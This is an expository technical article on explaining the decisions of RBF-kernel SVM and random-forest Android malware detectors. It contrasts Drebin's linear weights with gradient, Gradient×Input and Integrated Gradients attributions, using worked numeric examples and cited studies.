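# Explaining RBF-kernel SVMs and random forests used as malware detectors

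## Why can the decisions of these detectors not be read from their weights?

A malware detector is a program that sorts files into malicious and benign ones. The oldest kind compares each file with signatures, which are patterns from malware that analysts have already studied, so it misses malware that nobody has studied yet. Lin and Chang (2021), in *Towards interpreting ML-based automated malware detection models*, give this as the reason for the move to machine learning, because a classifier trained on many labelled files can recognise new variants that have no signature. The classifier gives each file a score and counts the file as malware if the score passes a threshold. The person who has to act on the alert may have no other information.

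Support vector machines (SVMs) with an RBF kernel and random forests are two common classifiers for malware detection. Both are nonlinear, so a feature of the file, such as a permission it requests, does not have the fixed effect on the score that it would have in a linear classifier. Much of the research on explaining malware detectors starts from Drebin, a linear detector for Android apps that shows what an explanation looks like in the simpler case.

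### Drebin and its list of weights

Static analysis inspects a file without running it, whereas dynamic analysis runs the file and records its behaviour. *Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) uses static analysis because monitoring an app while it runs uses too much of a phone's resources. An Android app is an archive, and Drebin reads two of the files inside it: the manifest, where the developer declares the parts of the app and what it needs from the phone, and the file that holds the compiled code. Drebin extracts strings from both files and groups them into eight feature sets.

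| Feature set | Source | Content or example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware components | manifest | android.hardware.telephony |
| Requested permissions | manifest | SEND_SMS |
| App components | manifest | names of the app's screens and background services |
| Filtered intents | manifest | BOOT_COMPLETED, the system's notice that the phone has restarted |
| Restricted API calls | code | calls to system functions that Android guards with a permission |
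| Used permissions | code | permissions that the app both requests and uses |
| Suspicious API calls | code | getDeviceId(), Runtime.exec() |
| Network addresses | code | IP addresses, hostnames and URLs |

The feature space has one dimension for each distinct string in the collection, which came to roughly 545,000 in the original work. An app is represented as a vector x, whose entry for each string is 1 if the string occurs in the app and 0 otherwise. Almost all entries are 0 because a single app contains only a tiny fraction of the strings.

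A linear SVM then looks for the flat surface that separates malicious from benign training vectors with the widest possible margin. Its score is

f(x) = w·x + b

where w holds one weight per feature and b is a constant. An app counts as malware if f(x) is at least 0. Because every entry of x is 0 or 1, the score is simply b plus the weights of the strings that the app contains. Drebin's explanation follows directly from this sum. It lists the present features with the largest weights towards malware and puts each into a ready-made sentence, for example one stating that the app uses a certain suspicious API call.

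For DroidKungFu, a malware family that tries to take full control of older Android phones, the top entries were the intent SIG_STR (2.02), the string system/bin/su (1.30) and the intent BATTERY_CHANGED_ACTION (1.26). These fit what analysts knew about the family. The su program gives an app full control of the phone, and the malware uses the two intents to trigger its background service. The figures are averages over the family, so a string that only some members contain gets less than its full weight.

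The Drebin data come from apps that Arp and colleagues collected between August 2010 and October 2012, mostly from the Google Play store and the rest from Chinese and Russian markets, websites, blogs and malware forums. They labelled an app malicious if at least two of ten anti-virus scanners on VirusTotal, a multi-scanner service, flagged it. After removing adware, they had 123,453 benign and 5,560 malicious apps. Melis, Maiorca and colleagues (2018) relabelled the data in *Explaining Black-box Android Malware Detection*, which extended Drebin's explanations to the RBF-kernel SVM and the random forest. They required five scanners to flag a malicious app and none to flag a benign one, which gave 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps, or about one malicious app in 23.

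In 2014 Drebin detected 94% of the malware at a false-positive rate of 1%, or one false alarm per hundred benign apps. Arp and colleagues trained it on a random two thirds of the apps, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over ten repetitions. Drebin found more malware than nine of the ten scanners, but the scanners raised fewer false alarms (0% to 0.3%). The random split makes the test easier, because the training set may contain apps newer than those in the test set.

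DREBIN still detected most malware when it was retrained on newer apps. In *A Deep Dive inside DREBIN* (2021), Daoudi, Allix and colleagues used apps from 2017, 2018 and 2019 and measured recall, the share of malware detected, at 0.918, 0.924 and 0.974. They trained and tested on apps from the same year each time, and they note that performance drops markedly when the training apps are older than the test apps. The feature list, however, has become unwieldy. *Reassessing feature-based Android malware detection in a contemporary context* (2023) reports three million distinct features in a contemporary collection, compared with 535,000 in the original data.

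### What a weight means in a linear detector

If one deletes the string system/bin/su from an app and changes nothing else, Drebin's score for the app changes by exactly the weight of that string. The change is the same in every app that contains the string. This is why the relevance values that Drebin reports are identical to its feature weights, as *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) points out.

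A weight in a linear SVM gives the effect of a feature on the score, given all the other weights, but does not show whether the feature is typical of malware. Melis and colleagues list the features with the most influence on the linear SVM for one malicious app. Among them is the permission RECEIVE_SMS, which has a negative value and so pushes the score towards benign, even though 38% of the malicious apps request it and only 2% of the benign ones do. The likely reason is that training sets all the weights jointly. Other features that go along with receiving text messages already have large positive weights, and a negative weight on the permission corrects for counting the same thing several times.

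Daoudi and colleagues also found that a raw weight of 0.966 does not show whether that feature decided the classification, because this depends on how many other features pushed the score in the same direction. The number of such features ranged from four to more than a hundred per malicious app. A list of the top five features is therefore nearly complete for some apps but omits most of the score for others. Explanations also varied within malware families. The top-five lists for 142 DroidKungFu samples contained 48 different features. At least 88.9% of the features in their data sets were component names and network addresses, which a developer can choose freely and change without altering what the app does.

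The weights w and bias b of a linear detector describe it completely. Anyone who has them can calculate an app's score by adding the weights of its strings to b, and can see how much each string contributed.

### The RBF-kernel SVM

An SVM with an RBF kernel has weights too, but they belong to training examples. Its score is

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

Here xᵢ is a training app, yᵢ is its label (+1 for malicious, −1 for benign), and αᵢ is a non-negative weight set during training. For most problems many of the αᵢ are zero, so only the training apps with positive αᵢ, called support vectors, remain in the sum. The exponential is the RBF kernel, which measures similarity. It equals 1 when two apps have identical features and falls towards 0 as their features become more different. The detector therefore compares a new app with every support vector and adds up the support vectors'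 labels, each multiplied by its weight and by its similarity to the new app.

With zero-or-one features, the squared distance ‖x − xᵢ‖² is the number of strings that occur in one of the two apps but not the other. Each differing string multiplies the similarity by exp(−γ). If γ is 0.01, the similarity is about 0.90 for two apps that differ in 10 strings and about 0.37 for two that differ in 100.

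Suppose now that one adds a string j to an app that lacked it. The app moves one step closer to every support vector that contains j and one step away from every support vector that does not. The score therefore changes by

Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) · (e^{±γ} − 1)

with the plus sign for support vectors that contain j and the minus sign for the others. The similarities inside this sum depend on every other string in the app. The same string can raise the score of one app a great deal, hardly affect another, and lower the score of a third, because the three apps lie near different support vectors.

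How far this matters in practice depends on γ. When γ times the number of differing strings stays well below 1, the exponential is nearly a straight line, and the score is close to that of a linear detector in which feature j has the weight 2γ Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢⱼ, where xᵢⱼ is 1 if support vector i contains the string and 0 otherwise. Such an SVM would be almost as readable as Drebin. As γ grows, the approximation fails, and a single weight no longer describes each feature's effect. Melis and colleagues chose γ by cross-validation from values between 0.0001 and 100, a range that covers both situations.

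### The random forest

A decision tree is a sequence of tests on single features. An app starts at the top, takes the branch that matches its value at each test, and ends in a leaf. The leaf holds an output, such as the share of malicious apps among the training apps that ended there. A random forest averages T such trees, each trained on a random part of the data:

f(x) = (1/T) Σₜ hₜ(x)

where hₜ(x) is the output of tree t. There are no feature weights anywhere in this formula. The numbers that training produces are the tests, their order and the outputs at the leaves.

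Each route from the top of a tree to a leaf is a conjunction of conditions, such as "requests SEND_SMS, and does not filter the LAUNCHER intent, and calls getDeviceId()". A feature matters only for apps that reach a test on it, which depends on the earlier tests. The same feature may appear in several places in one tree with opposite effects. A person can follow one small tree by hand, but a random forest averages dozens of large trees that test different features, so the reasons for a decision are spread over one route in each tree.

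### A rule with two features

A small example shows the difference. Suppose an app is malicious if it both requests permission to send text messages and contains a call to a certain server, and harmless otherwise. These two features allow four possible apps, and the table gives the scores that three detectors assign after training on all four. The RBF-kernel SVM uses γ = ln 2, so each feature on which two apps differ halves their similarity. Both SVMs separate the examples without error and with the widest possible margin. The tree tests the permission first and then the server call, and outputs the probability that the app is malware.

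| Features present | Linear SVM | RBF-kernel SVM | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | −3 | −1.4 | 0 |
| permission only | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| server call only | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| both | +1 | +1 | 1 |

All three detectors, including the linear SVM, classify all four apps correctly, so this rule does not require a nonlinear detector. In the linear SVM, the permission adds 2 to the score whether or not the server call is present. In the RBF-kernel SVM, it adds 0.4 when the server call is absent and 2 when it is present. In the tree, it adds 0 or 1. No single number can describe the permission's effect in the RBF-kernel SVM or the tree, because the effect varies from app to app.

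With two features, a table can list every possible app, but n features give 2ⁿ possible apps, and Drebin has hundreds of thousands of features. Anyone explaining a nonlinear detector therefore has to choose which of the many possible comparisons to report. They may compare the app with a slightly altered version of itself, with an empty app, or with an average over many combinations. These choices lead to different attributions for the same decision, and the detector's formula does not determine which is right.

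Two apps in the experiments of Melis and colleagues show the same effect on real data. The linear SVM classified a benign app that used text messages as malware, because the positive weights for the messaging features outweighed the rest. The random forest classified it correctly because several other features counted towards benign, although messaging still counted towards malware. The other app belonged to SmsWatcher, a malware family. The linear SVM detected it because it had learned large weights for three component names specific to that family, but the random forest missed it. Two cases are too few to show which type of detector finds more malware.

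### Local and global explanations, and two kinds of black box

A local explanation accounts for the score of one file, while a global explanation describes what the detector relies on across a whole set of files. For a linear detector, the weight vector w provides both: the full list of weights is the global explanation, and the weights of the strings present in an app are the local one. In a nonlinear detector, a feature's contribution can change from file to file, so a correct local statement, such as "the permission added 2 here", may be false of the next file. A global explanation then has to average over files, give the conditions under which a feature matters, or replace the detector with something simpler. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) formalises the last option as the problem of finding, given a black box and a data set, a predictor that mimics the black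 box and that people can comprehend as a whole.

The term "black box" refers to two obstacles to understanding a model. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) uses it for a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. *An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models* (2020) makes nearly the same distinction, between internals that people can see but not understand and internals that the observer does not know.

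An RBF-kernel SVM that an analyst trained herself is a black box only because it is complex. She can print every αᵢ and every support vector and still not see why a file got its score. A commercial scanner behind an online service is a black box because outsiders see only its verdicts on the files they submit. This would be true even if the scanner were a linear model with ten weights. *SoK* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022), a systematic review of explainable machine learning in security, uses the term for models that are too complex to understand. It classes linear SVMs and single decision trees as white-box models, and kernel SVMs and random forests as black-box models. It also notes that a readable model becomes unreadable if its designers replace the feature names with numbers.

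Explanation methods that use the slope of the score, such as Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients, need the detector's formula and a score that changes smoothly. The RBF-kernel SVM meets both conditions. A random forest's score changes in jumps, so these methods can be applied only to a smooth model trained to imitate it. Methods that follow an app's route through the forest need the tests in the trees and the values at their leaves, and methods that derive logically sufficient reasons need the model's full rules.

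Other methods only require submitting inputs to the detector and collecting its scores. Lin and Chang call these methods model-agnostic and include among them permutation importance, which shuffles one feature and records the loss in accuracy; surrogate models; LIME, which fits a simple model to the detector's outputs around one file; and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values. Some SHAP methods do use the detector's internals, to gain speed or exactness. An analyst who has the model can use any of these methods, but a customer of a closed product can use only those that work through queries.

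### What analysts want from an explanation

The most frequent use is triage, or deciding which alerts to examine first. In *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, Alharbi and Syed (2026) note that response teams receive more suspicious files than they can examine in depth. A score is enough to rank the files, but an investigator must also be able to justify why one came before another. Their framework therefore lists the static features that contributed most to each Windows program's score, so that the investigator can see which imported function or file section to open first. They offer these attributions as a guide to inspection, not as evidence. *EGAMA-RC* (2026), on malware traces in computer memory, similarly cautions that SHAP and LIME attributions do not prove that a feature caused harm.

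Interviews with practitioners support this, though the sample is small. For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues recruited 18 people who use, manage or build security tools, between late 2021 and September 2022. Ten wanted explanations to check whether the model was correct, which includes deciding whether to follow up an alert. Nine wanted to understand the security event. Fifteen expected a display of the most important features to help, while two thought that none of the four types of explanation offered would meet their needs. Some feared that a wrong explanation could lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack as a false alarm. Participants did not always find hand-written rules easier to follow, especially when the rules were complex or somebody else had written them.

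A list of features is too coarse for some tasks. *MalLoc* (2025) argues that analysts need to know where the malicious code is before they can validate a prediction or choose a countermeasure. A Drebin feature such as SEND_SMS records that a permission appears in the manifest but gives no location in the program.

Auditing a detector before deployment is a different job from handling its alerts, and different people usually do it. Nadeem and colleagues distinguish model users, such as the analysts who handle alerts, from model designers, who must verify that the detector works as intended. Of the studies they reviewed, 58% aimed to help users and only 22.3% supported designers. Designers care less about any single file than about patterns across thousands, so global explanations matter more to them. They may also want to know how easily an attacker could evade the detector, which is a known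 concern with linear models that rely on a few large weights.

An audit should also catch decisions that rest on accidents of how the data was collected. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates one such accident with Drebin's features. In AndroZoo, a large public archive of Android apps, about 80% of apps come from Google Play, but about 70% of the apps that at least ten scanners flag come from Chinese markets. A researcher who samples without attention to origin will therefore get benign apps mostly from Google Play and malware mostly from Chinese markets.

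A linear SVM was trained on two data sets to measure how the source of the apps affects detection. Both contained the same 10,000 benign apps from Google Play. One added 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese markets, and the other added 1,000 from Google Play. Recall was 0.964 with the Chinese-market malware and 0.846 with the Google Play malware. Accuracy fell only from 0.994 to 0.980, because ten elevenths of the apps were benign. The address play.google.com was among the five features that counted most towards benign, so the detector had partly learned to recognise which market an app came from.

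The address among the top features raised the suspicion that the detector relied on a shortcut, and the second data set showed how much of the detection rate depended on it. With a linear SVM, sorting the weights is enough to reveal such a feature. An RBF-kernel SVM or a random forest trained on the same apps could exploit the same shortcut, but its designer would have no list of feature weights to sort.

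## How does the gradient explain one decision of an RBF-kernel SVM?

Each weight in a linear detector is a slope, the change in the score per unit change in the feature. A nonlinear score also has slopes, but they differ from one app to the next. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed explaining a single decision by the slopes at that app's point. For a classifier that outputs the probability p(x) of the positive class, their explanation vector at a point x₀ is the gradient ∇p(x₀), which contains the partial derivative of p with respect to each feature. A positive entry means that a small increase in the feature would raise the probability, and the entry's size shows how steeply.

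This method was tested on a drug discovery problem where chemists already knew part of the answer. A Gaussian process classifier, a probabilistic relative of the SVM, used an RBF kernel to predict whether a compound causes mutations. It was trained on 2,000 compounds, each described by counts of 142 molecular substructures. In the 4,512 test compounds, nine out of ten substructures known to cause mutations had mainly positive gradients. One of the nine, the epoxide group, had gradients almost all just below zero in steroids. This agrees with the chemistry, since epoxides do not make steroids mutagenic. A linear model could not have shown this difference because it has only one weight for epoxides.

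The gradient describes the model's behavior, even where the model is wrong. Baehrens and colleagues note that a single outlier in the training data distorts the gradients around it even more than it distorts the predictions. This matters for malware detectors because their training labels come from scanners that sometimes make mistakes.

An SVM outputs a score instead of a probability, so Melis and colleagues used the gradient of the score f when they applied gradient explanations to Android malware detection.

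### Which support vectors enter the gradient

Write k(x, xᵢ) for the similarity exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) between an app x and a support vector xᵢ. The squared distance in the exponent is a sum over features, and feature j contributes (xⱼ − xᵢⱼ)², whose derivative in xⱼ is 2(xⱼ − xᵢⱼ). By the chain rule, the slope of the score in feature j is

∂f/∂xⱼ = −2γ Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ) (xⱼ − xᵢⱼ)

The constant b drops out. With zero-or-one features, the last bracket is 0 for every support vector that agrees with the app on feature j, so only those that disagree remain. If the app contains the feature, the slope is

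∂f/∂xⱼ = −2γ Σ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ), summed over the support vectors that lack feature j

If the app does not contain it, the slope is

∂f/∂xⱼ = +2γ Σ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ), summed over the support vectors that contain feature j

Support vectors that agree with the app on feature j add nothing to the slope, because their squared distance from the app in that feature is at its minimum, where the derivative is zero. If the app contains the feature, the slope is therefore positive when the benign support vectors that lack the feature outweigh the malicious ones that lack it. Each support vector counts in proportion to its weight αᵢ and its similarity to the app.

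### Gradient×Input on sparse data

The second formula gives a nonzero slope to almost any string that occurs in some support vector, whether or not the app contains it. Because Drebin vectors are almost all zeros, a ranking of the plain gradient fills up with features that the app does not have. Melis and colleagues found such explanations hard to interpret. They therefore multiplied each slope by the feature's value:

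vⱼ = xⱼ · ∂f/∂xⱼ

Absent features get zero, and present features keep their slope. They then divided v by its ℓ1 norm, the sum of its absolute values, so that the absolute values of an app's attributions add up to 100%. The explanation lists the features with the largest absolute attributions. For a linear detector, this gives the same ranking as Drebin's weights.

The method takes little compute because it needs only one gradient per app. *Android Malware Detection*, a tutorial for the Python library SecML, applies it to a linear SVM with 1,227,080 features.

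*Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, a later study by the same research group, gives an example for an RBF-kernel SVM. The app belongs to FakeInstaller, the largest malware family in the Drebin data. These are its six largest attributions:

| Feature | Gradient×Input, share of the total |
|---|---|
| permission SEND_SMS | +10.35% |
| call getNetworkOperator() | +10.05% |
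| intent LAUNCHER | −8.89% |
| call WakeLock.release() | −8.01% |
| permission READ_PHONE_STATE | +5.03% |
| permission RECEIVE_SMS | −5.00% |

The derivation above helps interpret the third row. An app that filters the LAUNCHER intent has a component that starts when the user opens the app. In the Drebin data, 96% of benign apps and 94% of malicious ones filter this intent, so the feature hardly separates the two classes. Its attribution comes entirely from support vectors that lack the feature, which are probably few. The attribution is negative because, among these few, the malicious ones outweigh the benign ones near the app being explained. As with the weights of a linear SVM, the sign does not show which class the feature is typical of.

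The attributions are also spread much more evenly across features for some apps than for others. The same study reports that no feature of a malicious app from the Plankton family has more than 1.89% of the total attribution, whereas the ten largest attributions of the FakeInstaller app make up 62% of its total.

### A detector with three features

Suppose an RBF-kernel SVM has only three features: SMS (the app can send text messages), NET (it can use the internet) and LAUNCH (it filters the LAUNCHER intent). The SVM has one malicious support vector with coefficient αy = +1 and one benign support vector with coefficient −1, and its parameters are γ = 0.5 and b = 0.

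| | SMS | NET | LAUNCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| malicious support vector | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| benign support vector | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| app to explain | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The app is identical to the malicious support vector, so their similarity is 1. It differs from the benign support vector in two features, so their similarity is exp(−0.5 · 2) = 0.368. The score is 1 − 0.368 = 0.632, and the detector classifies the app as malware.

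Only the benign support vector lacks SMS, so the slope in SMS is −2 · 0.5 · (−1) · 0.368 = 0.368. The app and both support vectors contain NET, so its slope is 0. LAUNCH is absent from the app and present in the benign support vector, so its slope is −0.368. LAUNCH therefore accounts for half of the plain gradient's total absolute value, even though the app does not have that feature. Gradient×Input sets LAUNCH to 0 and leaves SMS at 0.368 and NET at 0, or 100% and 0% after normalisation.

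One can check these numbers by deleting each feature and calculating the score again.

| Deleted | Similarity to malicious support vector | Similarity to benign support vector | Score | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 0.368 | 0.632 | |
| SMS | 0.607 | 0.607 | 0 | 0.632 |
| NET | 0.607 | 0.223 | 0.383 | 0.249 |

Deleting SMS lowers the score to 0, a drop nearly twice as large as the slope predicts. Deleting NET lowers the score by 0.249, although NET's attribution is 0. The score falls because the app loses more similarity to the malicious support vector (0.393) than to the benign one (0.145).

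The zero for NET is acceptable if the analyst only wants to know why the app was classified as malware, because NET does not help to tell the two support vectors apart and the app is still classified as malware without it. But the zero is an error if the analyst wants to know where the 0.632 came from, because removing NET lowers that value by more than a third.

Gradient×Input leaves out absent features, even when they affect the decision. Adding LAUNCH to the app would make it equally similar to both support vectors and lower the score to 0, so the absence of LAUNCH matters to this decision as much as the presence of SMS.

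### How far the slope and the deletion differ

The comparison can be made general. For a feature j that the app contains, let A be the sum of αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ) over the support vectors that contain j, and L the same sum over those that lack it. Together they make up the score without its constant: A + L = f(x) − b. Deleting j multiplies every similarity in A by exp(−γ) and every similarity in L by exp(γ), so the score drops by

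Dⱼ = (1 − e^{−γ}) A − (e^{γ} − 1) L

whereas Gradient×Input is −2γL. The slope at the app leaves out A and counts L about twice. If γ is small, both brackets are close to γ, and the drop becomes

Dⱼ ≈ γA − γL = −2γL + γ(A + L) = Gradient×Inputⱼ + γ(f(x) − b)

When γ is small, Gradient×Input differs from the effect of deleting a feature by about γ(f(x) − b), the same amount for every feature in the app. This approximation is very close at γ = 0.01, the value that cross-validation typically chose for the RBF-kernel SVM in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*. The difference is then about a hundredth of f(x) − b per feature. That is small compared with a large attribution, but in an app with a hundred features the differences add up to roughly f(x) − b.

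A constant shift does not change the order of the features when they are sorted from most malicious to most benign. It can change the order by absolute value, which is the order Melis and colleagues report, and it can change the sign of a small attribution. In an app with f(x) above b, a feature with a slightly negative attribution may raise the score.

The two measures nearly agree when the detector is nearly linear. SVM training makes the coefficients αᵢ yᵢ sum to zero, so if all similarities are close to 1, A and L nearly cancel and both measures approach the linear weight 2γ Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢⱼ.

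### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, objected to gradients because a function can be flat at the input even though a feature has greatly changed the function's value. Their example is a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient gives x no credit for the rise.

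Their remedy is to collect slopes along the way. One chooses a baseline x′, an input that stands for "no information", and moves in a straight line from x′ to x. The Integrated Gradients attribution of feature j is

IGⱼ(x) = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

The attributions add up to the difference between the two scores. To see this, let g(t) = f(x′ + t(x − x′)) be the score at position t on the line. By the chain rule, g′(t) is the sum over all features of (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) times the slope in feature j. Integrating g′ from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0) on one side and the sum of all IGⱼ on the other, so

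Σⱼ IGⱼ(x) = f(x) − f(x′)

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. It requires a function that is differentiable almost everywhere, a condition the RBF score meets because it is smooth everywhere. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) derives the same sum from the fundamental theorem of line integrals. Sarpong and Commey point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) that Gradient×Input has this property only for linear functions. In the three-feature example, the Gradient×Input attributions add up to 0.368, while the score is 0.632.

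For that example, take the app without any features as the baseline. It is equally far from both support vectors, so its score is 0. The line to the app runs through the points (t, t, 0). Along it the similarity to the malicious support vector is exp(−(1 − t)²), and the similarity to the benign one is exp(−(t² − t + 1)). The slopes are

- in SMS: (1 − t) exp(−(1 − t)²) + t exp(−(t² − t + 1))
- in NET: (1 − t) exp(−(1 − t)²) − (1 − t) exp(−(t² − t + 1))

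The first term integrates to 0.316 for both features. The second contributes +0.218 for SMS and −0.218 for NET. SMS therefore gets 0.534 and NET gets 0.098, which add up to the full score of 0.632. NET's attribution is now positive because, before the end of the line, increasing NET still brings the app closer to the malicious support vector.

The attribution of NET is still below the 0.249 drop from deleting it. The drops from deleting each feature separately add up to 0.881, while Integrated Gradients divides only 0.632 between the two. The deletion total is larger because the app matches the malicious support vector only if it has both features, so each deletion counts the full loss of the match.

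In practice, one approximates the integral by averaging the slopes at p evenly spaced points. With p = 1 and an all-zero baseline, the only point is the app itself, and the result is Gradient×Input. In the example, the attributions add up to 0.368 with one point, 0.573 with two and 0.618 with four. Sundararajan and colleagues report that the method works with 20 to 300 calls to the model. For a kernel model, *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) writes the attribution as a weighted sum with one path integral per kernel term, so one can compute each support vector's contribution separately.

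#### The baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, such as a black image for an image classifier. For Drebin features the obvious candidate is the all-zero vector, an app without any strings, and the study of the RBF-kernel SVM on Drebin features uses it. However, its score may not be near zero. The squared distance from the empty app to a support vector is the number of strings in that support vector, so the support vectors with the fewest strings affect the empty app's score most. If those are malicious, the empty app may get a high score, and the attributions then explain only how the real app's score differs from it.

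A different baseline gives a different explanation. If the baseline in the example is the benign support vector (0, 1, 1), whose score is −0.632, the attributions must add up to 1.264. SMS gets 0.632, NET gets 0 because the baseline and the app both contain it, and LAUNCH gets 0.632. LAUNCH's attribution is positive because the baseline has this feature and the app lacks it. This baseline shows an analyst what separates the app from one particular benign app, including the features the app lacks. An absent feature always gets zero with the all-zero baseline, just as in Gradient×Input.

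The straight line is also a choice. Sarpong and Commey stress that the total depends only on the two ends of the path, while each feature's share depends on the route. Adding SMS to the empty app first and NET second gives SMS 0.383 and NET 0.249. Adding them in the opposite order gives NET 0 and SMS 0.632.

#### Apps with half a permission

The line passes through intermediate points such as (0.5, 0.5, 0), which would represent an app that half requests two permissions. The SVM's formula gives a score there, but no such app exists, and the training data don't directly constrain the score at such points. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, considered three ways to deal with this. The simplest is to accept the model's values at the intermediate points. Another is to interpolate between the model's outputs at the real zero-or-one points, which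 turns the attributions into Shapley values but in general doubles the computation with each added binary feature. The third is to let the path jump from 0 to 1, which requires choosing an order for the jumps. They recommend the simplest because it is much faster.

Their experiment suggests that it does little harm. A neural network predicted house prices in Bangalore from 38 inputs, 36 of them binary. For each of 391 houses, they changed the features one at a time to those of another real house, in the order that should raise the prediction fastest according to the attributions. A method's score is the area between the resulting curve and a straight line, so higher is better. Integrated Gradients scored 0.572, Gradient×Input 0.206 and a random order −0.020. The plain gradient scored −0.093, worse than the random order. The comparison somewhat favours Integrated Gradients, which uses the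 second house as its baseline, while the two simpler methods do not use that house at all. The model was a neural network, so the result carries over to an RBF-kernel SVM only by analogy.

### Large γ and vanishing gradients

A support vector at distance d from the app contributes a slope of size 2γd exp(−γd²), multiplied by its weight. This slope is zero at d = 0, peaks at d² = 1/(2γ), and then falls back towards zero. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) also shows this fall for distant support vectors. With γ = 0.01, the peak is at d² = 50, or 50 differing strings, which is well within the range of real apps. With γ = 5, it is at a tenth of a string, a difference no two apps can have.

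If γ rises from 0.5 to 5 in the three-feature detector and everything else stays the same, the app's score rises from 0.632 to almost exactly 1.

| | SMS, γ = 0.5 | NET, γ = 0.5 | SMS, γ = 5 | NET, γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 0.368 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Gradient×Input, normalised | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.534 | 0.098 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Drop in score on deletion | 0.632 | 0.249 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

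At γ = 5, deleting either feature removes almost the whole score, even though the slopes are close to zero. Normalisation hides this because it divides a tiny number by itself, which gives SMS 100%, the same as at γ = 0.5. Anyone who uses normalised attributions should therefore check the length of the gradient before dividing by it.

Integrated Gradients gives attributions that add up to f(x) − f(x′), provided the gradient is averaged over enough points. As γ grows, the steep slopes along the line are confined to a short stretch close to the support vector, and an average over too few points can miss it. At γ = 100, the largest value Melis and colleagues tried in cross-validation, ten points give attributions that add up to 0.54 instead of 1. Comparing the sum with f(x) − f(x′) reveals the error.

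The score can have flat regions even when γ is small. With γ = 0.01, an app that differs from every support vector in at least 1,000 strings has a similarity of less than 0.00005 to each of them, so its score is close to b and all its slopes are close to zero. The gradient's direction can also be wrong in such regions. Baehrens and colleagues illustrate this with an SVM trained on points along a line, with one cluster per class. Beyond the outer edge of a cluster, the score returns towards zero, so the slope suggests that points further out are less typical of that cluster's class, even though no other class lies in that direction.

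They therefore explain an SVM through a smoother classifier that approximates it. This Parzen window classifier estimates the probability of a class at a point from the share of nearby examples that the SVM assigned to that class, weighting examples by distance with a Gaussian of width σ. On handwritten twos and eights, its labels differed from the SVM's on 2% of the test images. In one of their examples, the σ that best matched the SVM's labels gave zero vectors inside the class regions, as the flat SVM score does. A larger σ gave vectors pointing towards the boundary, but an even larger one made some point the wrong way. Melis and colleagues also suggest using a surrogate model where the gradient vanishes, as they do for the random forest.

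#### Rewriting the score

Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, avoid the flat regions without training a second model. An app is malicious if the malicious terms of the SVM outweigh the benign ones, and one can compare the logarithms of the two sums as well as the sums themselves. With b = 0, their function amounts to

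g(x) = (1/γ) [log Σ₊ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) − log Σ₋ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ)]

where the first sum runs over the malicious support vectors and the second over the benign ones. If b is not zero, it joins the sum that matches its sign. The function g has the same sign as f everywhere, so every decision stays the same, but the logarithm undoes the exponential that makes f flat. In the three-feature example, g is simply 2·SMS − 2·LAUNCH, whatever the value of γ. Its slopes are 2, 0 and −2, and they do not vanish. NET again gets zero, which is correct for g, because NET never affects which side of the boundary an app falls on in this detector.

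Their full method, LRP-SVM, divides g(x) among pairs of opposing support vectors and then among the features. They compared it with older methods on eleven data sets. For each test case, they removed features in the order of the attributions and recorded +1 as long as the SVM kept its original decision and −1 once the decision changed. The score is the average over the whole removal, so lower is better. Occlusion in the table replaces one feature at a time with its mean and records the change, which resembles the deletions above.

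| Data set | γ | Gradient×Input | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion | LRP-SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.503 |
| Raisin | 0.3 | 0.646 | 0.606 | 0.617 | 0.611 |
| Diabetes Risk | 3 | 0.351 | 0.352 | 0.318 | 0.234 |
| Car Evaluation | 3 | 0.203 | 0.035 | 0.090 | 0.058 |
| Real Estate | 10 | 0.573 | 0.428 | 0.388 | 0.385 |
| Wine Quality | 10 | 0.460 | 0.355 | 0.359 | 0.277 |

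Bley and colleagues first rescaled their data so that the median distance between two examples was 1, so these values of γ are not directly comparable with those for Drebin. If two typical Drebin apps differed in 100 strings, γ = 0.01 on the original features would correspond to γ = 1 after the same rescaling.

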